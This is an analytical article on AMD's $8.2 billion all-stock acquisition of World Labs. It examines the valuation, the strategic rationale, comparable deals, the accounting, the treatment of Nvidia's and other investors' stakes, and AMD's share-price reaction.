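At AMD's own ratio of market value to revenue, World Labs would need annual revenue of about $440 million to be worth $8.2 billion. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AMD had revenue of $13.38 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $53.5 billion. AMD's market capitalisation in late September was roughly $1 trillion, nearly 19 times that rate. If World Labs earned the $440 million entirely from Marble subscriptions at an illustrative $35 a month, it would need more than a million paying subscribers. Its actual revenue was very probably much lower, since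 it had about 70 employees and had opened Marble to everyone less than a year before the deal.

Another method, discounted cash flow, adds up the cash a company should generate in each future year, counting later amounts for less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 received next year is worth $100 today. Outsiders cannot estimate the yearly amounts for World Labs, but they can ask how large those amounts would have to be to justify the $8.2 billion price.

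Suppose AMD wants a 10% annual return and gets nothing for the first three years, because a new chip takes about that long to design and bring to market. After that, World Labs adds the same amount to AMD's profit each year until the benefit runs out. The table also shows the revenue needed to earn that profit at a 26% margin, which was AMD's third-quarter profit margin before certain costs such as stock compensation.

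| How long the benefit lasts | Extra profit needed each year | Extra revenue needed each year | Share of AMD's current revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $2.9 billion | $11.1 billion | 21% |
| 10 years | $1.8 billion | $6.8 billion | 13% |
| 20 years | $1.3 billion | $4.9 billion | 9% |

These amounts are after World Labs' running costs, including the computing power for training its models. The figures in the revenue column are probably too high, because extra sales of a chip AMD has already designed bring in more profit than the average sale.

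AMD's growth also makes the target easier to reach. Wheatley reported that the company expects its server revenue to double in 2027. If AMD's total revenue doubled too, the $6.8 billion in the middle row would be about 6% of the new total.

World Labs has to add about 0.8% to AMD's market capitalisation to pay for itself. If the research has only a one-in-five chance of succeeding, success has to be worth about $41 billion, or 4% of AMD. Although that seems small for a company whose shares almost tripled in nine months, the same arithmetic would justify any $8.2 billion purchase by a company of AMD's size, so the case depends on what World Labs in particular can add.

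### Can model researchers help design better chips?

AMD's main argument is that World Labs can help it anticipate changes in AI. A chip designer has to predict what its customers will want to run in about three years, and the people who build new kinds of AI models may see changes coming earlier. According to Gibson, Lisa Su said that to build the computing systems AI models will run on, a company needs to know in depth how those models are changing, and AMD expects World Labs' knowledge to help shape its future product plans.

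A model's requirements affect how a chip for it should be designed. For example, a world model that has to produce 30 frames a second has about 33 milliseconds for each one. A chip that handles thousands of requests at once very cheaply, but takes 100 milliseconds to return each result, would be fast enough for many chatbots but too slow for this model. A memory connection can also carry twice as many 4-bit numbers as 8-bit numbers in the same time, so if researchers know that a type of model still works well with 4-bit numbers, designers can devote more of the chip to processing them.

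It is less clear how far ahead researchers can predict changes in AI workloads. Wheatley described AMD's CPUs as suddenly back in vogue because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, create so much work for them. AMD had spent years trying to catch up with Nvidia in GPUs when this change revived demand for its older product line. This supports AMD's view that changes in workloads are worth a great deal of money. But it also suggests that such changes can surprise the whole industry, and AMD profited from this one without owning World Labs.

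World Labs' researchers also specialise in three-dimensional scenes, while much of the demand for AMD's data centre chips comes from language models and agents, which AMD's customers know far more about than they do. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues are strong researchers with wide experience, so some of their judgement will carry over, but their foresight would be best in a part of the market that is still small.

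Owning a research lab could help AMD judge when to risk designing hardware closely around today's models. Such hardware can be much faster and cheaper to run than a general-purpose GPU, but it loses value if developers move to a different kind of model. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas, whose chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, described the company's approach as building the hardware around the model. When the World Labs deal closed, Su spoke of the need to "optimize compute platforms and models together", EconoTimes reported, which fits the Taalas purchase well.

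The purchase could improve AMD's software sooner than its chips. Developers run programs on AMD's GPUs through ROCm, the company's counterpart to Nvidia's widely used CUDA. World Labs' engineers can find faults and slow spots in ROCm as they train their models, and AMD can fix many of these without waiting for a new chip. This work could bring returns well before the fourth year in the table above, although the two companies were already doing some of it as partners.

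### Why buy the lab when AMD already had a partnership?

AMD and World Labs had worked together since 2025, and AMD already owned a minority stake, so the price should be judged against what full ownership adds. If the partnership was already giving AMD most of the technical insight it needed, $8.2 billion was a lot to pay for the rest.

AMD has committed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Wheatley, which is less than the price of World Labs. The investment gives AMD a stake in one of the leading AI developers, which is also a large customer. Anthropic agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 GPUs, and AMD promised "deep engineering collaboration" as part of the deal, so Anthropic can tell AMD's engineers what its models need. OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta use AMD's Helios systems, which are complete racks of GPUs, so AMD can learn about workloads from them too.

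But these customers may not want to tell AMD everything about their plans, because they also buy from Nvidia and several of them design their own chips. AMD also has to be careful, because a customer that sees its designs years in advance could use them when bargaining with a rival. World Labs' staff can now look at unfinished AMD designs and suggest changes, and AMD can ask them to run experiments that would make no commercial sense for an independent start-up.

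Ownership also keeps World Labs away from competitors. An independent World Labs could have moved its work to Nvidia's chips or sold itself to another company. This was worth more to AMD if another buyer was interested, but neither company has said that one was.

Li's reasons are mostly about what World Labs gains. She wrote that AI without a focused hardware effort is limited in efficiency and scale and "remains trapped in the digital world", as Oreskovic reported. She also expected AMD's resources and engineers to speed up her team's research. These reasons explain why World Labs would want to sell, but they help to justify the price only if the faster research makes AMD more money.

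Buying World Labs may also have made it less valuable to AMD as a customer. When an independent lab chooses AMD's GPUs over Nvidia's, other customers can take that as a sign that the chips are good, but they will learn much less from the choices of a lab that AMD owns.

AMD also owns World Labs' models and software, but the researchers can leave. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, with an exception for owners who sell their business. AMD could probably hold the founders to such an agreement more easily than other staff, most of whom it would have to keep with pay and interesting work. If the main benefit is knowledge about future models, AMD could lose much of it within a couple of years even if the deal goes smoothly.

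### Will world models sell more AMD chips?

Analysts commenting on the deal focused on AMD's position against Nvidia. *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack* (Singal, 2026) quotes Shrish Pant of the research firm Gartner as saying that AMD "can't win just by selling cheaper chips". Pant said World Labs would let AMD offer everything from hardware to finished models. Parv Sharma of Counterpoint Research thought the purchase could narrow the software gap with Nvidia, which has its own world models (Cosmos), robot models (GR00T) and simulation tools (Omniverse and Isaac). Sharma described physical AI, meaning AI for robots, vehicles and other machines, as potentially one of the next multi-trillion-dollar opportunities.

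Pant and Sharma give good reasons for AMD to want a company like World Labs, but those reasons would apply equally at $2 billion or $20 billion, so they don't justify paying $8.2 billion. It is also generous to call AMD "full-stack" after the deal. Nvidia has spent years building its robotics software and has partners such as the self-driving company Wayve, and adding about 70 people will not quickly give AMD an equivalent. Singal described the effect more modestly, as narrowing Nvidia's lead "a little".

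The size of the future market is an even weaker argument for the price. If robots and self-driving cars need huge numbers of chips, AMD can sell chips for them whether or not it owns World Labs. It already makes processors for robots, including the recent Ryzen AI Embedded X100 line, as Deutscher noted. The relevant figure is how many more chips AMD sells because of the purchase. If physical AI became a $100 billion chip market, for example, and World Labs raised AMD's share from 10% to 12%, the purchase would add $2 billion of revenue a year. That is less than a third of the $6.8 billion a year needed if the benefit lasts ten years.

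World Labs could help AMD sell chips by making its models run especially well on AMD's hardware. A robotics company that uses the models to build training environments would then have a reason to buy from AMD. Nvidia has had great success with this approach, giving developers useful software that works best or only on its GPUs. But the approach conflicts somewhat with AMD's promise of an open ecosystem, which customers value partly because it lets them change supplier.

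Large-scale demand for world models has not yet appeared in AMD's results. Data centre products brought in 64% of its third-quarter revenue, but the growth Wheatley described came from agents and from racks of GPUs for large AI developers. AMD is paying before that demand has appeared, which is sensible if waiting would have meant a higher price or losing the team to someone else.

Atlas, World Labs' newest model, adds only a little to the case. According to Deutscher, it can generate videos and images from text and add visual effects to existing footage, as well as rebuild real places for robots to train in. That gives World Labs possible customers in film and advertising as well as robotics. However, World Labs itself ran the published comparisons between Atlas and competing models, and could choose the scenes, measures and rivals. The results are therefore weak evidence that Atlas is far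 enough ahead to affect the price.

AMD may have had better evidence, since as a technical partner it could have tried Atlas privately before agreeing to the deal. The most useful test for AMD would compare the cost of generating a scene of a given quality on its own GPUs and on Nvidia's. Even a clear lead for Atlas might last only months, while the chips the team helps to design will not be on sale for years.

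### What does $117 million per employee mean?

The $8.2 billion price works out to about $117 million per employee, assuming World Labs has 70 employees. The companies did not confirm the headcount when they announced the deal, Oreskovic noted, so this figure is approximate. It would be $137 million with 60 employees and $82 million with 100.

On average, employees will receive far less than the price per employee, because a large part of the payment goes to World Labs' outside investors. AMD also bought models, software, SceniX's robotics technology and whatever remained of the $1 billion World Labs raised in February. If $700 million of that was left, for example, the price without the cash was $7.5 billion, or $107 million per employee.

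An average is also misleading when a few people matter much more than the rest. AMD made Li chief scientist of the whole company and is unlikely to have paid the same price without her. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some star researchers more than $100 million over several years, so some individuals can command sums of this size, but it would be very surprising if all 70 people at World Labs could.

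Price per employee can even fall when a company gets stronger, as it would have if World Labs had hired 30 good engineers just before the sale.

### Comparable deals

Technology companies have paid large sums for small AI and engineering teams before. The figures below are rounded and come from press reports at the time. Some of these deals combined a licence with hiring, so the headcount sometimes includes only the people who moved, not the whole staff.

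| Deal | Reported price | People | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and io, 2025 | $6.5 billion | About 55 | $118 million |
| AMD and World Labs, 2026 | $8.2 billion | About 70 | $117 million |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | $2.7 billion | About 30 | $90 million |
| Databricks and MosaicML, 2023 | $1.3 billion | About 60 | $22 million |
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | $650 million | About 70 | $9 million |

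OpenAI's purchase of io, a hardware start-up that the designer Jony Ive co-founded, looks much like the World Labs deal. Like AMD, OpenAI paid in shares and already owned part of the company, about 23%, so it issued only around $5 billion of new stock. But io was designing consumer devices, and OpenAI's shares had no public market price, so it is hard to say what the sellers' stock was worth. The purchase shows that AMD was not alone in paying this much for a small team, though OpenAI may have overpaid too.

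Google licensed Character.AI's chatbot technology and hired its founders and some of its staff, while the company carried on without them. Part of the money bought out investors in Character.AI, which Google did not take over, so dividing the total by 30 people exaggerates what Google paid for each. Microsoft made a similar deal with Inflection, which was struggling to find a business model for its chatbot, and most of that money reportedly went towards repaying Inflection's investors. World Labs had just raised $1 billion and was under no such pressure to sell.

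MosaicML helped businesses train their own language models and already had paying customers, so Databricks could judge part of the price by revenue. Databricks also bought it before competition for AI researchers had pushed prices to their later levels. Price per person is not much use for deciding whether AMD paid a fair price, because AMD paid more than five times too much if MosaicML is the best guide but the going rate if io is.

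Funding rounds for other world model companies are a closer comparison. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun launched in March 2026 after leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, reportedly raised about $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. Including the new money, its valuation was about $4.5 billion, close to the $5 billion reported for World Labs a few weeks earlier. Investors in early 2026 were evidently willing to value a world model lab with a famous founder at several billion dollars, even if it had no product.

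The AMI Labs figure is weaker support for AMD's price. Like World Labs' February investors, AMI Labs' backers bought minority stakes and could hope to sell them later to a company like AMD, whereas AMD was the final buyer. AMD paid about 1.8 times AMI Labs' valuation for control of a company that was two years older and had a product on sale. Those differences make a premium reasonable, but both valuations came from the same wave of enthusiasm for world models and could both prove too high.

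AMD's purchase of Taalas would be a helpful comparison, since the buyer and much of the reasoning were the same, but AMD gave no price for it.

### How AMD will divide the price in its accounts

US accounting rules require AMD to divide what it paid among the things it acquired. It first values the assets it can identify separately, such as cash, computers, finished technology and unfinished research, and subtracts any debts. The rest of the price is goodwill.

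Acquisition accounting rules do not count a skilled team as a separate asset, even when it is the main reason for the purchase, so its value is included in goodwill. AMD assigned about $23 billion of the $49 billion it recorded for Xilinx to goodwill, a little under half. Goodwill will probably make up a larger proportion of the World Labs price, because Xilinx had built up products and customer relationships over decades and World Labs has few of either.

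Some of the $8.2 billion may not count as purchase price. If employees receive AMD shares only if they stay, AMD has to treat the shares as pay for future work and record the cost over the years employees take to earn them. The same can apply to founders who agree to give up part of their payment if they leave early.

A hypothetical split of the $8.2 billion shows how much the categories matter. It leaves out taxes and the fall in AMD's share price around the closing, which would lower the total.

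| Part of the price | Illustrative amount | Effect on AMD's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and other net assets | $0.7 billion | Little |
| Technology | $1.5 billion | $300 million a year for five years |
| Future employee pay | $0.8 billion | $200 million a year for four years |
| Goodwill | $5.2 billion | None, unless AMD writes it down |

In this example, AMD spends $8.2 billion but at first records costs of $500 million a year. Even those costs would be hard to see in the adjusted profit that AMD emphasises to investors, and someone who followed only that figure could conclude that World Labs had cost AMD almost nothing. The $3.47 billion that Wheatley reported for the third quarter appears to leave out stock compensation, and AMD's adjusted results normally also exclude the yearly cost of acquired technology.

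AMD's third-quarter accounts could not include World Labs' operating costs or a final division of the purchase price, because the quarter ended on 26 September 2026, the day the companies signed the agreement, and the purchase closed seven weeks into the next quarter. World Labs will first appear in the accounts for the quarter and year ending on 26 December, which AMD would normally publish in early February 2027. AMD can then revise the division as it learns more, until November 2027 at the latest.

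AMD has to check at least once a year whether its goodwill has lost value, but it checks a whole division rather than World Labs alone. If AMD places the goodwill from the purchase in its data centre business, which is probably worth hundreds of billions of dollars, World Labs' research could fail completely without causing a write-down. AMD listed write-downs and the loss of key employees among the risks in its Taalas announcement, but these are standard warnings that do not point to a particular problem.

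## What happened to the stakes of Nvidia and other earlier investors?

Nvidia most likely received AMD shares on the same terms as World Labs' other investors, though this was unconfirmed as of 5 December 2026. 권, citing AMD's SEC filing, reported that the new shares went to World Labs' existing shareholders but did not name them. Even if Nvidia owned a tenth of World Labs, it would have received less than 0.1% of AMD.

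### How large was Nvidia's stake?

Verdict reported that Nvidia's venture arm, NVentures, took part in World Labs' 2024 fundraising, and World Labs named Nvidia among the investors in its February 2026 round. Neither said how much Nvidia invested or what percentage it owned. When World Labs announced the sale in September, it did not say what its investors would receive.

World Labs' *About Us*, an undated company page, lists 20 backers, including Intel, which, like Nvidia, competes with AMD. Any point about a rival holding AMD shares therefore applies to Intel too.

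Autodesk is the only investor in the February round whose contribution is public. If the round valued World Labs at $5 billion including the new money, Autodesk's $200 million bought 4% of the company, and AMD, Nvidia, Fidelity, Sea, Emerson Collective and others together bought another 16%. Nvidia probably bought well under 10% of the company in that round. It would also have kept whatever stake NVentures bought in 2024, less later dilution.

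The table shows what different stakes would be worth at the announced price. It assumes that every World Labs share received the same payment and that AMD has about 1,647 million shares after the deal.

| Stake in World Labs | Value at $8.2 billion | AMD shares | Share of AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $82 million | 150,000 | 0.009% |
| 2% | $164 million | 300,000 | 0.018% |
| 5% | $410 million | 749,000 | 0.045% |
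| 10% | $820 million | 1,498,000 | 0.091% |

The share counts are slightly too low if AMD issued no shares for the part of World Labs it already owned. If AMD held 5%, for example, the owners of the other 95% split all the new stock and received about 158,000 shares for each 1% of World Labs they held.

Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion in late September, so even a $410 million stake would be less than 0.01% of its market capitalisation. The company has little reason to tell its shareholders what happened to a holding that small.

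### How can a merger bind a small investor?

Most buyers acquire a start-up through a merger, because a direct purchase would need every shareholder to sign a sale contract and any one of them could refuse. The buyer sets up an empty subsidiary, which merges into the start-up. Each of the start-up's old shares then automatically becomes a right to the agreed payment, even if its holder voted against the merger.

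Most venture-backed US start-ups are incorporated in Delaware, where a sale generally requires approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the outstanding shares. A private company can collect the shareholders' votes in writing, without a meeting. Venture investors usually also negotiate a separate vote for preferred shares, which lets them block a sale as a group, but an investor with a few percent can rarely block one alone.

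Many start-ups also have a drag-along agreement. If the board and specified majorities of shareholders approve a sale, the agreement requires the remaining shareholders to support it and not challenge it in court. Large investors may have a board seat, and many receive regular financial reports and the right to invest in later funding rounds. A corporate investor sometimes negotiates a right to be told of a takeover offer early enough to make its own.

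These terms are common, but World Labs has not published the ones it agreed with Nvidia. If Nvidia had a right to advance notice, it could have considered a rival bid, but there is no evidence that it had that right or made a bid.

### Shares, cash, an earlier sale or a court case

AMD described the purchase as all-stock. As a large company, Nvidia could easily have qualified to receive AMD shares in a private placement, though it might have needed antitrust clearance because it competes with AMD.

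The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act generally covers acquisitions of voting shares worth more than about $134 million (the 2026 threshold), and it can also apply to a seller who receives the buyer's stock. Passive investors who hold up to 10% are exempt, but the agencies do not normally treat a competitor as passive. A stake of about 1.6% in World Labs would have put Nvidia over the threshold. The usual 30-day wait would have fitted into the 46 days between the announcement and the closing, and outsiders might never learn of a notification because these filings are confidential. AMD could also have held back some of the shares due to Nvidia until the wait was over.

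Paying Nvidia in cash would have required a special provision. Buyers in all-stock deals often pay cash for fractional shares, and sometimes to small holders who do not qualify for a private placement, but neither exception covers Nvidia's stake. The companies could still have agreed on cash to keep a competitor from becoming an AMD shareholder, but paying cash for a large stake would be hard to reconcile with the description "all-stock".

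Nvidia could have sold its stake before 13 November, but it would have needed a buyer, and start-ups commonly restrict share transfers or reserve the right to buy the shares first. After the announcement, a buyer would have known what AMD was paying and would probably have wanted a discount for the risk that the deal failed. Nvidia had no obvious reason to accept a lower price, since it could take the AMD shares and sell them later.

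It could also have refused the payment and used appraisal rights, which let a shareholder ask a court to set the fair value of its shares and order payment in cash. Delaware generally denies appraisal to holders of listed shares who receive other listed shares, but that exception would not apply here because World Labs was private.

Only shareholders who did not vote for the merger can demand an appraisal. When shareholders approve a merger in writing, the company must notify those who did not consent no later than ten days after closing, and they then have 20 days to demand an appraisal. For World Labs, the last day to do so would normally be 13 December 2026. A dissenter would then have until mid-March 2027 to file a court petition.

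This timing gave dissenters an unusual advantage, because holders who had not yet committed could have seen AMD's shares fall 13.9% over 13 and 16 November before choosing between AMD stock and a claim for cash. The court would value World Labs as of the closing and normally add interest.

Even so, an appraisal claim would probably not have been worth bringing. Delaware courts give heavy weight to the price in a properly run sale and exclude any value that comes from the merger itself. When Hewlett-Packard bought the network equipment maker Aruba for $24.67 a share, dissenting shareholders sued and were awarded $19.10 in 2019. AMD bought World Labs largely for what the two companies can do together, and a court would subtract that kind of value. Nvidia may also have waived its appraisal rights in a drag-along agreement, and Delaware's Supreme Court has enforced such waivers against sophisticated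 investors.

### Would AMD shares give Nvidia influence or information?

A 5% stake in World Labs would have become about 0.045% of AMD's votes, far too little to elect a director or change the result of any realistic vote. Even all 14,978,322 shares that AMD issued for World Labs would be less than 1%. An investor normally has to disclose its holding publicly once it passes 5% of a listed company, which for AMD is about 82 million shares, more than five times the number issued.

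A company that owns part of a competitor may compete less hard, because it recovers some of the profit it loses to that competitor. This effect would be tiny for Nvidia. With 0.045% of AMD, it would recover about $450,000 of every $1 billion in profit that moved from Nvidia to AMD. Nvidia's stake in Intel, about 4% bought for $5 billion in December 2025, is nearly 90 times as large in percentage terms.

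AMD shares also bring no special access to its chip designs. Nvidia would receive the same reports as any other small shareholder.

Nvidia's access to information about World Labs was more of a concern before the sale. Nvidia was an investor while the start-up was tuning its models for AMD's GPUs, and investors often receive financial reports and technical updates that the public does not. Start-ups usually reserve the right to withhold sensitive material from competing investors, and AMD would have had good reason to insist on confidentiality in the partnership. Nothing suggests that Nvidia learned AMD's secrets this way. Nvidia ceased to be a shareholder when the deal closed, so any information rights that depended on its shares would normally have ended then.

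### AMD's own earlier stake

AMD was already an investor in World Labs, but it did not give the size of its stake when it wrote about its two investments. Since AMD would not have paid itself, a 5% stake, for example, would have reduced the number of new shares it needed to issue by 5%, or $410 million worth at the announced price.

AMD's share price around the closing suggests that something reduced the number of shares. EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026) gives closing prices of $504.80 on 30 October, down 10.88%, and $466.84 on 2 November. The 10.88% fall implies a price of about $566 on 29 October. These three days were the first of the ten in the share formula. For the ten-day average to reach $547, the price implied by the announced $8.2 billion, the other seven days would have had to average about $562, a fifth above the 2 November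 close.

Such a recovery was possible, as AMD reported record revenue on 3 November. But if the other seven days averaged $500, the ten-day average was about $504 and the new shares accounted for only $7.55 billion. AMD would have covered the remaining $650 million, or 8% of the price, in some other way, possibly through its own stake in World Labs or employee awards. Because the remainder could include awards, 8% would not be an estimate of the stake itself. The calculation also uses closing prices instead of daily VWAPs, and the two could differ noticeably on such volatile days.

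AMD's second-quarter report shows $763 million of other income in the first half of 2026, including $598 million in the second quarter. That leaves $165 million for the first quarter, when World Labs announced its $1 billion round. If AMD values private stakes as Autodesk does, it would have marked up the World Labs shares it bought in 2024 to the new price then.

At a February valuation of $5 billion, the shares AMD bought in 2024 would have quadrupled in value, for a gain of three times what it paid. A gain of at most $165 million means AMD paid at most $55 million. That would have bought 5.5% of World Labs at a $1 billion valuation, diluted to about 4.4% by the February round. This limit is rough, because losses on other investments could have hidden a larger gain and the February valuation is uncertain. It also excludes whatever AMD bought in February. AMD spent $844 million on long-term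 investments in the first half, according to the same report, but that total is too broad to show how much went to World Labs.

When a company buys the rest of a business it already partly owns, US accounting rules require it to revalue its old stake on the closing date. Suppose AMD owned 5% of World Labs and carried the stake at $250 million. If World Labs was worth $7.5 billion at closing, based on AMD's share price that day, the stake would be worth up to $375 million, and AMD would add a gain of up to $125 million to its fourth-quarter profit. The stake's value could be a little lower because a minority stake does not carry control.

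AMD would receive no cash from this gain, which would arise because AMD had agreed to pay more than the February investors had paid. The $375 million would then count towards the cost of World Labs, along with the $7.125 billion of new shares issued for the other 95%.

### Did Lisa Su invest personally?

In Oreskovic's paraphrase, Li described Su as "a great friend and early investor" in World Labs. Li was more likely referring to AMD's investment under Su's leadership than to an investment of Su's own money.

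AMD's venture arm is documented as an investor from 2024. Verdict named a dozen individuals who took part that year, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Andrej Karpathy and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Su was not among those named, but Verdict introduced the list with "such as", so it may be incomplete. In the 2026 round, Latham & Watkins represented AMD as a company.

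Oreskovic's article does not mention Su having a personal stake in World Labs or recusing herself from AMD's decision to buy it, so it gives no evidence of a conflict of interest. A short news article could easily leave out a recusal, though. Directors with a stake in a company that their own company wants to buy normally tell the board and leave the decision to colleagues without one.

Two kinds of filing could show whether Su had a stake in World Labs. Executives must report most changes in their holdings of company shares on Form 4 within two business days, so if Su received AMD shares at the closing on 13 November, her report was due by 17 November. AMD's next proxy statement, which it sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, must describe transactions of more than $120,000 in which a director or executive had a material interest. At the announced price, 0.0015% of World Labs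 was worth that much. The proxy statement would be the better place to look if Su received cash for a stake.

### Where could Nvidia's AMD shares appear?

Nvidia's Form 13F for 31 December 2026 will be the first that could include AMD shares from the World Labs purchase. The SEC requires this quarterly list of US-listed shares from investors who manage at least $100 million of them, and Nvidia has filed the form since early 2024. It is due 45 days after the quarter ends, but that day is a Sunday and the next is a public holiday, so the deadline is Tuesday 16 February 2027.

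The previous list is easy to misread because it was due on 16 November, three days after the deal closed, but covers holdings on 30 September, when World Labs was still independent. Any AMD shares Nvidia held then came from outside the deal, so the list is useful mainly as a baseline.

This method worked for an earlier AMD purchase. Amazon owned part of ZT Systems, the server company AMD bought in March 2025, and its next Form 13F listed 822,234 AMD shares worth $84.4 million, Jon Peddie Research reported. That was almost 10% of the shares AMD had issued for ZT. If Amazon had no other AMD shares and received the same mix of cash and stock as the other owners, it had owned about a tenth of ZT.

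Nvidia's stake could be estimated in a similar way. If Nvidia lists 450,000 AMD shares in February and had none in September, it probably owned about 3% of World Labs.

If Nvidia lists no AMD shares, it probably held none at the end of December. It can leave a holding off the form only if the holding is below both 10,000 shares and $200,000. At $471 a share, $200,000 is about 425 AMD shares, equal in value to 0.003% of World Labs.

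A missing entry would have several possible explanations. Nvidia might have received cash, sold its World Labs stake before the closing or demanded an appraisal. It might also have received AMD shares and sold them before the end of the year, despite the resale restrictions. AMD registered the ZT shares so their new owners could sell them, and it may have done the same for World Labs' investors. AMD might also still have been holding back Nvidia's shares, or the SEC might have let Nvidia keep the position confidential for a time.

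If AMD registers the World Labs shares for resale, the prospectus would be more useful than Form 13F, because it normally lists the selling shareholders and how many shares each owns.

Form 13F is less useful for tracking some of the other investors' stakes. Fidelity manages so many funds that any AMD shares it received for World Labs stock could go unnoticed in a much larger AMD position. But US mutual funds have to list their private holdings individually, so if a Fidelity fund bought World Labs shares, its reports should show how it valued them. Those valuations could also help establish what World Labs was worth in February.

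Autodesk may have owned 4% of World Labs, which would have become about 600,000 AMD shares. It could carry its old stake at cost for long periods, but it has to revalue listed shares every quarter, so AMD's share price would start to affect Autodesk's reported profit in the quarter ending on 31 January 2027.

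## Why did AMD's shares fall after the announcement?

AMD's shares fell 3% to 4% on Monday 28 September 2026, but that was before AMD announced the World Labs purchase in the evening. Many other chip shares also fell that day, several of them by more. In the first full session after the news, AMD's shares hardly moved. They did slightly worse than other chip shares for a day or two, then rose to a record on 6 October.

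### When did the fall happen?

AMD's shares had fallen 3% to $612.29 by 9:49 a.m. in New York, 19 minutes after trading opened, according to *美股CPU双雄跌幅扩大，超威半导体股价下跌3%*, a brief from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. That price implies a close of about $631 on Friday 25 September. An hour later the shares were down 5.09%, as 每日经济新闻's *美股芯片股多数走低 Arm跌近10% 费城半导体指数跌3%* (2026) reported. They then recovered some of the loss, and 钛媒体's summary of closing prices, *美股收评*, lists AMD among the companies that ended the day between 3% and 4% down.

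| New York time | AMD's share price | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 25 September, close | About $631 | |
| Monday 28 September, 9:49 a.m. | $612.29 | −3% |
| Monday, 10:52 a.m. | About $599 | −5.09% |
| Monday, close | $606 to $612 | −3% to −4% |
| Monday evening, after the news | Roughly unchanged | |
| Tuesday 29 September, close | About $608 | Close to zero |
| Wednesday 30 September, midday | $602.40 | −1% |

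"Roughly 4%" is therefore a rounded-up version of Monday's fall at the close. At its worst that morning, the fall was larger.

AMD's shares stayed roughly flat on Monday evening after the news came out. Evening trading is thin, so this is weaker evidence of how investors judged the deal than a flat price in a normal session would be. Even so, if investors had thought the deal would cost AMD 4% of its value, some would have sold that evening.

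A leak probably does not explain most of the fall. AMD and World Labs signed the agreement on Saturday, so some people knew about it before trading opened on Monday. But Arm, Qualcomm and Intel all fell further than AMD, and none of them was buying World Labs. AMD's price also recovered after mid-morning, which would be odd if word of a bad deal had been spreading. Daily prices cannot rule out that a leak added a little to the fall.

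### How much of Monday's fall was specific to AMD?

An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that market or sector movements do not explain. The simplest way to calculate it is to subtract the return on a benchmark, such as a share index, from the share's return. If a share falls 5% on a day when its sector falls 3%, its abnormal return is −2 percentage points.

How AMD's fall on 28 September compares with the market depends heavily on the benchmark. The table uses mid-morning figures from 每日经济新闻 for the chip companies and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a widely used index of chip shares. For the Nasdaq Composite, it uses closing figures and takes AMD's fall at the close as 3.5%.

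| Benchmark | AMD | Benchmark's move | AMD's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite, at the close | −3.5% | −0.92% | −2.6 points |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, mid-morning | −5.09% | −3.00% | −2.1 points |
| Intel, mid-morning | −5.09% | −6.11% | +1.0 points |
| Average of Arm and Qualcomm, mid-morning | −5.09% | −8.49% | +3.4 points |
| Nvidia, mid-morning | −5.09% | +1.68% | −6.8 points |

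AMD's shares did worse than the chip index but better than those of the other companies best known for designing CPUs. Intel is probably the closest match, since it competes with AMD in both PCs and servers. Nvidia is a poor benchmark for that day because it had good news of its own, a $150 billion increase in its share buyback limit. Nvidia also has a large weight in the chip index, so its rise made the index look stronger than most of the companies in it.

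Subtracting the Nasdaq's return also assumes that AMD normally moves one for one with the Nasdaq, when its swings are usually larger. Researchers often correct for this with a number called beta, which measures how far a share typically moves when the market moves 1%. They estimate it from perhaps 200 earlier trading days, then calculate:

abnormal return = share's return − (alpha + beta × market's return)

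Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market does not move, and is usually close to zero. If beta were 2, for illustration, AMD would normally fall 1.84% when the Nasdaq fell 0.92%, and the abnormal return would shrink from −2.6 to about −1.7 percentage points.

Depending on the benchmark, between zero and about 2.5 percentage points of Monday's fall were specific to AMD, and all of that part came before the announcement.

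### What else was happening that day?

The market reports gave no reason for the fall that was specific to AMD. One of several possible reasons is that some investors may have taken profits on chip shares, which had risen very fast a week earlier. On 21 September AMD gained 10% and Intel 12.1%, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026). AMD's market capitalisation first passed $1 trillion that day.

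Investors were also selling US government bonds. 中国证券报's *美股下跌，芯片、光通信股逆势大涨* (2026) reported that the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds went above 5.6% on 29 September, its highest in more than 20 years. Higher yields tend to hurt companies whose value depends on profits many years away, because investors discount those profits more heavily. However, chip shares rose on the 29th while yields were still climbing, so yields explain at most part of AMD's fall the day before.

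Shares in Meta, a large AMD customer, fell 4.79% on the 28th. Meta's fortunes can affect AMD's. *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally* (Ruberry, 2026) linked that milestone partly to the popularity of Meta's new AI assistant, Muse. But both companies' shares could have fallen for the same reasons, so Meta's fall does little to explain AMD's.

### How did the shares react once the news was out?

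AMD's shares barely moved on Tuesday 29 September, closing at about $608 after a Monday close of between $606 and $612. The Tuesday figure is calculated from Wednesday's price, which was $602.40 around midday, down 1% (Moadel, 2026, *Intel Rises 3% as Chip Contender Caps Off Surprisingly Strong September*).

The chip index rose 1.32% on Tuesday, while the Nasdaq slipped 0.09%. AMD therefore underperformed the chip index by about 1.4 points and roughly matched the Nasdaq. The percentages behind these prices are rounded, so AMD's true return relative to each index could be more than a point higher or lower.

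By midday on Wednesday, AMD was about 1.1% below Monday's close. Chip shares had risen about 1% over the same period, counting a 0.29% dip in a chip-share fund on Wednesday, so AMD trailed them by roughly 2 percentage points. Moadel wrote that dilution and World Labs' undisclosed revenue had drawn "some investor scrutiny", but did not quote or name any investors.

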